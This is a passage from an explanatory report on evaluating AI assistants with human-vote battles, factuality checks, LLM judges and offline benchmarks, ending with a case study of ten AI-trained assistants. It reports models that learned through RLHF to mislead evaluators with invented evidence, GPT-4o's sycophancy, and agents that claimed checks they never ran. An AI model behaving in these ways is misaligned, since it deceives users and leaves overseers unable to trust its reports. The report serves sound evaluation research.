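The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. The rates are rough because the samples were small and the researchers knew what they were looking for, but the gap in the last row is too wide for these problems to explain.

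In an earlier part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in answers while another gave the same answers an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals, lowered it much less.

Training can also make a model more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answer people approve of. They trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes to predict which answer people would prefer, then trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to earn high rewards from it. The language model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each choice was right.

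After the training, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, but the model was hardly more accurate. On questions it got wrong both times, they accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model was better at inventing evidence that looked real and at keeping its arguments consistent. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where the reward came from passing two simple tests. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs before training and 47.9% after. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, so the original reward had caused the problem.

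Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and their evaluators judged whether each answer was correct rather than choosing between two. In a battle, the voter has one extra clue, because if the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The voter still has to work out which, and gets no warning when both contain the same mistake.

### Citations as decoration

Many voters appear to count links to sources without opening them. Miroyan and colleagues found that search agents won more votes when they cited more sources, with a coefficient of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. Citations to pages that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and citations to irrelevant pages had almost the same one, 0.27. Citations to pages that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

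The study was observational, so voters may have preferred answers with many citations for some other reason. For instance, an agent that searches more may write a fuller answer and also cite more pages that are only loosely related. But if voters had been opening the links, irrelevant ones should have helped much less than relevant ones.

Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media also tended to get more votes, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to get fewer. In the rejected answers that Miroyan and colleagues read, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for a request about current events. Voters may have been right to reject the answers that cited such articles.

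### Arena's factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026 Arena added an optional adjustment to its text and search leaderboards that measures errors directly. Arena draws a random sample of battles, splits each answer into separate claims, and keeps those that someone could check on the web. It would keep "The current US president is 82 years old" but not "the current president is doing a good job". AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a true claim as one that credible sources on the internet support. Arena calibrates the agents' estimates against a set of human-verified claims.

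The average probability over all the claims in an answer is its truth score, t. The two truth scores give each battle a second result, between 0 and 1, alongside the human vote:

factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t of A − t of B) / T))

T is a constant that Arena sets so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer with a truth score of 0.9 would get a result of 0.73 against one with 0.8. When an answer contains no checkable claims, special rules apply:

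- If only one answer makes checkable claims and they are true on the whole, the result is a tie.
- If only one answer makes them and they are false on the whole, that answer loses.
- If neither answer makes any, the battle counts only through the human vote.

Arena then looks for the single set of scores that best predicts both kinds of result. It does this by minimising a combined loss, a measure of how far the predictions miss:

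combined loss = (1 − w) × loss on human votes + w × loss on factuality results

The weight on factuality, w, is 25% by default. At that weight, a model that leads another by 40 points on votes but trails it by 120 on factuality ties with it overall. An agent that makes no claims can't lose on factuality, but it would do badly on votes, which have three times the weight.

Arena has checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged about five claims each. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the real share is likely lower, but mistakes are still common enough to matter. Models were least accurate on legal and government questions.

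Most models that lead on human votes lose points as the weight on factuality rises. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gain or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models lose or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Across models, votes and factuality have only a weak positive correlation. Nearly every company's preference scores have risen over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. Among Google's models, the older Gemini 2.5 series was still the most factual in July 2026.

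This is stronger evidence of a gap between votes and accuracy than the older experiments, because it comes from current models answering real users. But the truth score has limits. Every claim counts equally, so a wrong legal deadline lowers the score no more than a wrong date in an aside. Because the score is an average, an answer with two errors in 20 claims scores the same as an answer with one error in 10. The score doesn't account for omissions, such as a letter that never mentions the deadline. An error that credible websites repeat will also count as true.

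A team can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. It could draw 50 of its 200 battles at random and have someone who knows the subject check the claims in both answers, without being told which agent wrote each one. At five claims per answer, that is about 500 claims. The checker could also mark which errors would have harmed the user, which an average of probabilities can't show.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

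In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI's offline evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.

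Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and several testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So the company had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then tested it largely on the same thing. A team that tunes an agent on battle votes and then judges it by more battle votes runs the same risk, because neither the tuning nor the evaluation will account for what voters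 overlook.

The case also shows that an A/B test can make up for the weaknesses of battles only if it runs long enough and measures the right thing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If ChatGPT encourages a rash decision, the user may give the response a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later.

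Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and describe known limitations when it releases an update.

The team could run a simple check of this kind itself by writing 50 requests in pairs that differ only in what the user hopes to hear. For example, one customer asks whether to put all their savings into a single share, while another says they have already decided to and are excited about it. If the agent warns the first customer and congratulates the second, the team has found a fault, even though the second customer might well have voted for that reply.

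### Where the user is the authority

None of this makes votes a poor substitute for expert opinion in general, because many requests have no correct answer that an expert could supply. Whether the letter about the boiler should be firm or friendly depends on how the tenant gets on with the landlord and how cold the flat is, and the tenant knows both. A reviewer who later prefers the other letter may be assuming different circumstances. Miroyan and colleagues note of their own data that only the person who wrote a request knows the intention behind it.

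Experts don't always agree with one another either. The graduate students who rechecked Chatbot Arena votes sometimes disagreed, even after checking the facts. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts rejudge 100 search battles, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the difference between voters and experts is therefore ordinary disagreement rather than voter error.

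Voters also respond to more than appearances. Miroyan and colleagues ran 544 battles in ordinary chat between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations so that links could not sway voters. The two versions were about level overall, but voters preferred the search version on factual lookups (p = 0.012), where its answers typically gave more precise names, dates and figures. The researchers compared several kinds of request, so this preference could still be due to chance.

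Even votes that look pointless may contain information. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,000 Arena battles in which the user typed only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of them, compared with 72.5% of all battles in the same data. Jung and colleagues suggest that these choices were arbitrary, but they may also reflect taste, because two replies to a greeting differ in almost nothing but tone. If the same models keep winning these battles, voters have a real preference. Such votes are useful for choosing an assistant's manner, but they should not be used to judge which assistant gives better legal advice.

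Arena similarly argues that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", because an agent that talks with people has to communicate well. It worries that a polished answer can hide an error, so it now measures errors separately instead of treating style as a sign of them.

To tell a preference from an oversight, the team could go back to a sample of voters, show them the same answers with the checked claims marked, and let them vote again. If a tenant still prefers the friendlier letter after seeing that both are accurate, the vote reflects taste, and the team should respect it. A tenant who switches after learning that the friendlier letter cites a repealed law probably overlooked the error in the first vote.

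### Which qualities a vote can measure

How much the team can learn about a quality from a vote depends on how well the voter could judge it. Voters can judge some qualities just by reading the two answers, but others require checking that few people do before they vote. Some effects appear only after the vote or fall on people who have no vote.

| Quality | When and to whom it shows | Evidence to add to the votes |
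|---|---|---|
| Tone, clarity and layout | To the voter, on reading | None needed |
| Fit with what the user meant | To the voter, on reading | None needed |
| Accuracy of claims | After checking, unless the voter knows the subject | Claim checks on a random sample |
| Support for citations | After opening the links | The same sample, with each source read |
| Working code or formulas | After running them | Automatic tests |
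| Truth of the agent's account of its own work | After reading a log of its actions | Comparison of the account with the log |
| Results of advice | Weeks or months later | Follow-up questions to users |
| Flattery and dependence | Over many conversations | Paired requests and a longer A/B test |
| Harm to other people | To someone who did not vote | Review by someone with no stake in the answer |

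An agent's account of its own work matters more as agents take on longer tasks. In October 2026 Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions of such work and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have done checks they had never done. A user who reads "I have tested all the links" will usually be pleased and has little reason to doubt it.

Harm to other people is the hardest case for a battle test, because the voter may benefit from it. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter that will frighten the landlord into acting, and one agent invents a safety inspection. The tenant may find that letter more useful and vote for it, even after a fact-check. Even careful voting leaves out the landlord's view.

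The team can combine the extra evidence with the votes in one score, as Arena's factuality adjustment does. This suits a general ranking but lets popularity make up for errors. At the default weight, 40 points of preference offset 120 points of inaccuracy, which a bank might not accept for mortgage advice. The bank could instead set a separate minimum standard for errors, requiring a new assistant to win at least 55% of its battles, with undecided votes counted as half, and also to make no more harmful errors than the present assistant on the same sample of requests. Under this rule, the bank would keep its present assistant if a candidate won 62% of its battles but made twice as many harmful errors.

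## How battles differ from offline benchmarks

The bank's limit on harmful errors already relies on something close to an offline benchmark, which differs from a battle test in most practical ways.

| | Battle test | Offline benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tasks | Usually the voters, as they go | The organisers, in advance |
| What counts as right | What the voter prefers | What the answer key, program or LLM judge accepts |
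| Repeating a run | Only roughly, because voters and requests change | Same tasks each time, but an LLM judge may change its verdicts |
| Exposure to training data | Low for new requests | High once the tasks are public |
| Cost and delay | Hundreds or thousands of votes, over days or weeks | Often a few dollars and under an hour |
| Score | Relative to the opponents | Absolute with an answer key, relative with a reference model |

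An absolute score is easier to compare over time. An agent that got 85 of 100 sums right last year and gets 90 of them right this year has improved on those sums. Chen and colleagues found that the standards of Arena's voters rose, whereas an answer key stays the same. But once every agent gets 98 or more right, the benchmark can no longer rank them, while voters can still prefer one to another.

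Fixed tasks also become less reliable over time. A model may have seen them in training and learned the answers. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the answer key can go out of date too. An agent that finds this week's mortgage rate gets no credit if the key still contains last year's.

### A correct answer that loses the vote

Suppose a customer asks how much interest a £10,000 loan would cost over five years at 5% a year, with equal monthly repayments. One agent replies only "£1,323", which is right. The other explains that 5% of £10,000 is £500 a year, so five years will cost £2,500, which is wrong because the customer owes less each month. A benchmark with an answer key gives the first agent full marks and the second none, but a voter who can't do the sum may well prefer the answer with an explanation.

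Voters can also have a good reason to prefer the longer answer. If the second agent also arrives at £1,323 and adds that repaying over three years would save about £530, both agents get the same mark under the answer key, although the second was more helpful. An update that helps an agent get more sums right but makes it drop the explanations would raise its benchmark score but could lower its win rate.

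### Imitating battles with an LLM judge

Several benchmarks are designed to combine the speed of an offline test with the open-ended requests of a battle. Like a battle, AlpacaEval compares the tested model with a fixed reference model. An LLM judge reads each instruction and an answer from each model, and the score is the tested model's win rate.

Longer answers raised this score, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction similar to style control. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods that uses the benchmark, explains the correction. A program learns to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the tested model and the difference in length between the answers. It then estimates each choice with the effect of length removed and averages the results. Developers can still influence the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*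 (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

AlpacaEval's tasks are mostly simple or factual, and about 20 of them ask for recipes. *WildBench* (2024) describes a benchmark built from harder requests that real users had sent to chatbots, often with several constraints. People reviewed every task. The LLM judge can grade each answer separately or compare it with a reference model's answer. Separate grades show whether an answer is good enough, but they again depend on how strict the judge is.

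Arena-Hard takes its requests from Arena. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) argues that a good benchmark should separate models clearly, reflect what people prefer in real use, and change often enough that models can't learn it. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the program that selects the requests, using seven qualities such as complexity and real-world application. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results for 72 models on the original 500 requests, with GPT-4 comparing each answer with one from GPT-4-0314 on a five-level scale. An evaluation cost about $20 in 2024, and the ranking agreed closely with Arena's.

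The people who wrote the requests in an offline benchmark no longer take part, so the judge has to guess what they wanted. Selecting hard requests also changes the mix of requests. When critics used a gain on Arena-Hard as evidence about the live site, Arena replied that 500 fixed prompts with an LLM judge and no human labels were not representative of its battles.

Other hybrids use fresh questions and automate the rest. In *Auto-Arena*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, one model writes questions for two others, which compete over several rounds, and a committee of models judges them. In DR-Arena, a model writes questions from current web pages, with a checklist of facts and their sources. It compares two research agents' answers and asks harder follow-up questions until one agent is clearly ahead.

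In a test of six agents, DR-Arena's ranking differed from Arena's only in the order of the bottom two. Gao and colleagues suggest that voters overlooked invented numbers in the better-written answers. That is plausible, but the two agents were only 5 points apart on Arena, so chance could also explain the swap.

### Running the same judge twice

An LLM judge's verdicts can vary even when the requests and answers stay the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare GPT-4.1 mini's answers with those of the reference model, o3-mini, on 500 requests from a newer version of Arena-Hard. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100.

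Between any two of these runs, however, an average of 21.2% of requests changed outcome between win, loss and tie. The score barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 requests that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Close verdicts were the least stable. About 43% of perfectly balanced verdicts changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of strong preferences.

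When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about 4 points. A score difference of that size between two published evaluations may therefore come from the judge's instructions.

### What happens when the judge changes

In November, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that changing the judge can have a larger effect. Han and Kim had five models rejudge 4,000 Arena battles from 2025 between nine systems, each with a single request and a decisive vote. Each judge saw every battle twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If it chose a different system the second time, the battle counted as a tie.

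Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before they requested the verdicts. They later dropped a sixth judge for a logistical reason, after seeing some of the results.

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Match with the voters' ranking (tau) | Significant results that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
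| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Tau, used earlier for reference models, measures how closely two rankings match. The nine systems form 36 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that the judge reversed the voters' order for two pairs, 0.67 for six and 0.17 for 15. The last column covers the 23 pairs for which the voters had a statistically significant favourite. Han and Kim had expected a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

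The kappas are low partly because the sample contained no human ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and the judges called ties in 12% to 22% of battles. One person's vote is also noisy. Rankings average out much of that noise, so the difference between a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.17 is more worrying. Tau is still a rough measure with only nine systems, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor match.

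A second judge was only a limited safeguard. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a result for only eight pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to settle on the voters' favourite in eight of the 23 pairs.

The larger Claude models matched voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. The larger models may give more weight to correctness than voters do, but Han and Kim did not test this. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that stronger judges had less position bias and less preference for long answers, but still had some of both. Judges also differ in the direction of their biases. Soumik found in *Judging the Judges* that Gemini models preferred longer answers while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

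A judge may also favour its own answers. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) reported that models chose their own answers 70% more often than human voters did. Han and Kim saw a related pattern. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

Some of what looks like self-preference may be error, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise another model's wrong solution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) corrected for this, and only 51% of earlier findings remained significant. Leaving a judge's own answers out of the test doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour related models trained on their output.

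Judges agree more when they have a specific list of things to check. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, had a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model mark 9,874 checklist items as pass or fail. The two models agreed on 93% of the items and ranked the agents in much the same order. But DeepSeek passed 82% and Qwen 88%, so an agent close to a required pass rate could succeed with one judge and fail with the other. The agreement also doesn't show that either judge was right, because the test had no human verdicts to compare them with.

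### Estimating votes before they arrive

Another option is to train a model to imitate voters. On 30 July, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval scores, which give a new model a provisional rating before people have voted on it. The scores come from a reward model that was trained on millions of Arena votes and gives any answer to a request a single number.

To rate a new model, Arena samples real requests that another model answered in recent battles and has the new model answer them too. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula like the one in Arena's factuality adjustment converts the difference in scores into the new model's chance of winning. If that chance is 73%, the new model gets 0.73 of a win and the other model gets 0.27. Arena adds these partial votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the ratings as usual. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels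 the result "AutoEval" and updates it once there are enough human votes.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate more than 40 models released later. The reward model picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their real ratings were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15. These are small gaps, since a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%. The reward model was also 8% to 10% more accurate at predicting votes than general-purpose LLM judges such as GPT-5.

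AutoEval keeps the real requests and an estimate of what voters like. It can't collect new opinions, so Arena has to keep retraining the reward model as tastes change. A new model could also get a misleading score if its answers differ greatly from those in the training votes. The reward model probably also misses the mistakes that voters miss, because it learns from their votes.

### Freezing expert battles

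Expert battles are too expensive to repeat for every new version of an agent. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make them reusable. They recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The experts compared anonymous literature reviews side by side, some written by people and some by AI. They voted separately on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness, choosing each time from the same four options as on Arena.

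The researchers then saved about 3,000 of these judgments, with the topics and both drafts, as a versioned dataset called LitReview Bench. Anyone can recalculate the rankings from the same votes or test whether an LLM judge agrees with the experts. But the dataset can't directly score a new agent, because no expert has voted on its drafts. To score one, the team needs new battles or a judge it can trust.

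An ordinary LLM judge was poor at predicting the experts' ratings. The experts rated the human drafts highest for overall usefulness, at 1,669 points, with GPT-5.2 second at 1,449. The judge, a Qwen model, gave 2,490 points to GPT-5.2 and only 310 to the human drafts. It agreed with a second LLM judge about 75% of the time but with the experts only 61% of the time. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time, so differences in taste don't fully explain the LLM judges' poor match with them.

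Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it earlier expert votes on reviews with a similar topic or structure, along with research suggestions from human drafts. Its rank correlation with the experts' overall ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The improvement was largest for research suggestions, where the judge may partly have learned to favour ideas like those in the human drafts. The researchers warn that such a judge could reward familiar academic styles, and recommend using it for development and for sorting drafts, with experts still reviewing the results.

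### Which test suits which decision

**Regression checks** look for things that an update has broken, and an offline benchmark is best for these. Suppose the current assistant gets 450 of 500 tasks right and the updated one gets 452. The update may have fixed 22 tasks and broken 20, and the team should read those 20. Such failures are easy to find when answer keys or programs grade the tasks. If an LLM judge grades them, the team should first run it twice on the old answers, because otherwise they may mistake inconsistent grading for faults in the update.

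A team deciding **whether to release** a new assistant should use battles if it wants to know whether users would prefer the new version. It can run the offline checks first to avoid collecting votes on a version with an obvious fault. Then it can compare the new version with the current one on its own users' requests. An LLM judge can replace some of the voters only if the team has checked it against human votes on similar answers.

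Safety limits need an absolute standard. If an assistant must never reveal another customer's balance, it doesn't matter whether voters prefer it to the current one. The team should write tasks designed to cause the failure and decide beforehand how many failures it will accept. If it sees no failures in 300 independent attempts, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on attempts of that kind is below about 1%. If an LLM judge marks the answers, a person should check samples of both the answers it passes and those it fails.

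**Model selection** can use all of these tools in turn. Public benchmarks and AutoEval scores can cut a long list to five candidates, and an offline test on the team's own tasks can cut those five to two. If the team then splits its 3,000 battles between the two and 20% of votes are undecided, each candidate gets about 1,200 decisive votes against the reference. That is enough to detect a true win rate of 54% with 80% power. If the battles were split among all five, the true win rate would have to be 56.4% to be detected with the same power.

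## A full example with ten assistants and one reference model

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models can turn a raw language model into a useful assistant on their own, and then improve it with users' votes. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In October 2026, they tested the same ten assistants in battles and on offline benchmarks, then repeated both after further training. They published enough counts, intervals and settings for readers to check how much evidence supports each headline result.

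### The assistants and the reference

Ten AI models acted as trainers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All ten started from the same base model in the Nemotron 3.5 Lightning family, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 11 August. The base model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. A base model can continue a text but hasn't learned to hold a conversation. This one also didn't stop at the end of an answer, so every trainer had to teach it to stop.

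The trainers worked from 29 September to 5 October. Each had up to 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 of credit for running itself, and chose its own data and methods. They were told to produce the strongest possible model, and that it would be evaluated on unseen tests and by human evaluators. The instructions didn't mention safety.

The reference was NVIDIA Instruct, which NVIDIA made from the same base model as the ten assistants. This was a good choice because any difference between it and them comes from the later training. The researchers ran it with reasoning turned off, which is closest to how the trainers' assistants answer. It scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with reasoning off and 82% with reasoning on, so an assistant that ties with the reference has matched NVIDIA's model on its weaker setting.

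Each trainer made only one attempt, and luck played a part. Two trainers joined about two days late, one of Kimi K3's jobs waited almost 31 hours in a queue, and Step 5 Preview couldn't submit its best version because it had cancelled the job that produced that version. The experiment lets us compare these ten assistants, but it is weak evidence about which AI model is the best trainer.

### From 1,685 votes to 795

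The battle site ran for four days, online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models in San Francisco. Visitors could write a question or draw one from a bank of mostly real users' opening questions to chatbots. They then chose one of the same four buttons as on Arena. Each assistant kept the system prompt and settings its trainer had selected, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.

The site drew pairs evenly at first. NVIDIA Instruct joined on the third day, when the site also began to favour pairs with close ratings. On the last day, 20% of battles included the reference model.

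The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. They also dropped their own votes and all votes from browsers where most votes failed this check. Some battles were attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102. That rules out much random clicking, but an off-topic answer is far easier to spot than a false claim.

| | First arena | Second arena, after more training |
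|---|---|---|
| Votes in ordinary battles | 1,685 | 1,444 |
| Removed | 394 | 125 |
| Accepted | 1,291 | 1,319 |
| Decisive | 1,003 | 1,002 |
| Ties | 159 | 183 |
| "Both are bad" | 129 | 134 |
| Used for ratings | 795 | 1,096 |

Like Arena's text leaderboard, the ratings exclude battles in which both assistants could search the web. This rule alone removed 496 accepted votes from the first arena.

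The checks rejected 23% of votes in the first arena and 9% in the second. The researchers say only that another filter removed "noisy votes". Without the exact rule, or a count of removed votes for each assistant, outsiders can't tell whether the filter affected the ranking.

The voters were also an unusual group, since many people at a language-model conference know how chatbots fail and some build them. A language model classified 18% of the questions as requests for analysis, 15% for an explanation, 13% for facts, and 12% each for advice and mathematics. Only 7% were requests for a piece of writing.

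### Was the best assistant level with NVIDIA's?

Huang, Wang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings, counting a tie or "both are bad" as half a win for each side. They set the average rating of all 11 models at 1,000 instead of fixing the reference model at a chosen score. The last column of the table shows benchmark progress on a scale where the base model is 0% and NVIDIA Instruct is 100%.

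| Trainer of the assistant | Rating with style control | 95% interval | Rating without style control | Benchmark progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 | 1,040 to 1,154 | 1,161 | 76% |
| NVIDIA (the reference) | 1,094 | 990 to 1,200 | 1,182 | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,038 | 992 to 1,087 | 1,043 | 47% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,025 | 983 to 1,067 | 992 | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 979 to 1,070 | 1,064 | 52% |
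| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,002 | 955 to 1,046 | 983 | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 982 | 937 to 1,026 | 962 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 935 to 1,024 | 967 | 41% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 892 to 988 | 913 | 45% |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 885 to 983 | 936 | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 815 to 952 | 796 | 41% |

Without style control, NVIDIA Instruct led the Astra-trained assistant by 1,182 to 1,161, a gap that predicts a 53% win rate. Style control, which estimates how people would vote if the answers had equal length and formatting, lowered NVIDIA Instruct by 88 points to 1,094 and the Astra-trained assistant by 66 points to 1,095. The researchers' main finding is that people rate the two equally after this adjustment.

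There are too few votes to establish this. NVIDIA Instruct has the widest interval in the table, probably because it joined late and took part in fewer battles. The one-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 120 points either way, so its true win rate could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The margin may be too small, because the bootstrap resampled battles rather than voters, and some visitors to a conference stand probably voted many times.

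There is much stronger evidence that the Astra-trained assistant was one of the best of the ten, because its interval lies entirely above those of five others. The order of the four assistants behind it is uncertain, with only 36 points between Grok and MiniMax.

### What length and formatting contributed

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. A taste for length doesn't fully explain these figures, because the assistants that wrote the shortest answers were also poor in other ways. The DeepSeek-trained assistant had a median answer of 61 tokens, and a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, or about two short sentences. Someone who asks for a comparison of two mortgages and gets two sentences has good reason to vote for the other answer.

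The style coefficients are an attempt to separate these effects. The table converts each coefficient to rating points, for an answer that has one standard deviation more of the feature than the opposing answer.

| Feature | First arena (95% interval) | Second arena (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) |
| List items | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) |
| Headers | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) |
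| Bold text | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) |

In the first arena, lists had the largest coefficient (0.294 in log-odds), and the interval for length included zero. In the second, length had the largest coefficient (0.394), and the estimate for bold text was close to zero. Length and formatting tend to go together, so a fit to 795 votes can easily attribute one feature's effect to another. The change in the estimate for bold text therefore doesn't show that voters changed their minds about it within two weeks. The total adjustment for an assistant is probably more stable than the four separate coefficients.

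Style control reduced the spread among the ten assistants from 365 points to 208 and raised the DeepSeek-trained one by 91 points, though it stayed last. Even after the adjustment, ratings and median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.72. The votes aren't enough to determine whether this is because the better assistants also wrote more or because the adjustment missed part of the advantage of length.

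### Votes beside the benchmarks

The researchers ran 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. They converted the capability scores to a common scale:

progress = 100 × (assistant's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score)

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, for example, the base model scored 14.6, the Astra-trained assistant 46.0 and NVIDIA Instruct 66.0, so the assistant closed 61% of the gap between the other two. An assistant's overall progress is the median share of the gap it closed across the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points.

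Some individual benchmarks matched the voters' ranking much better than this overall measure did.

| Measure | Rank correlation with votes, without style control |
|---|---|
| WildBench (chat answers, LLM judge) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (chat answers, LLM judge) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median answer length | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.77 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 |
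| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With ten assistants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The overall correlation of 0.73 exceeds that, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The result supports the claim that assistants with better benchmark scores tended to win more votes. Answer length predicted votes about as well here, so the result doesn't show that benchmarks are a better guide.

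WildBench's 0.95 is too high to be a lucky pick from 20 benchmarks. But it is probably higher because WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied most of the site's question bank. WildBench's LLM judge may also share the voters' preference for full answers. A team whose customers ask different questions shouldn't expect so close a match.

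The low correlation for AIME has a more specific explanation, which is that the battle site gave one assistant much less room to reason than the benchmark did. The assistant that Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 66.7% on these problems, three times NVIDIA Instruct's 21.7%, but came eighth of ten with voters, or ninth without style control. Its trainer had used long reasoning traces, and its correct answers to competition problems took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The benchmark allowed 32,768 tokens, but the battle site allowed only 2,048. In 8.6% of its answers on the site, the hidden reasoning used up the limit and the site had to ask for a final answer.

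AIME also has only 30 problems, and three of the assistants solved none of them. The benchmark barely separated the assistants below first place, so the 0.10 is weak evidence about whether voters value mathematical skill.

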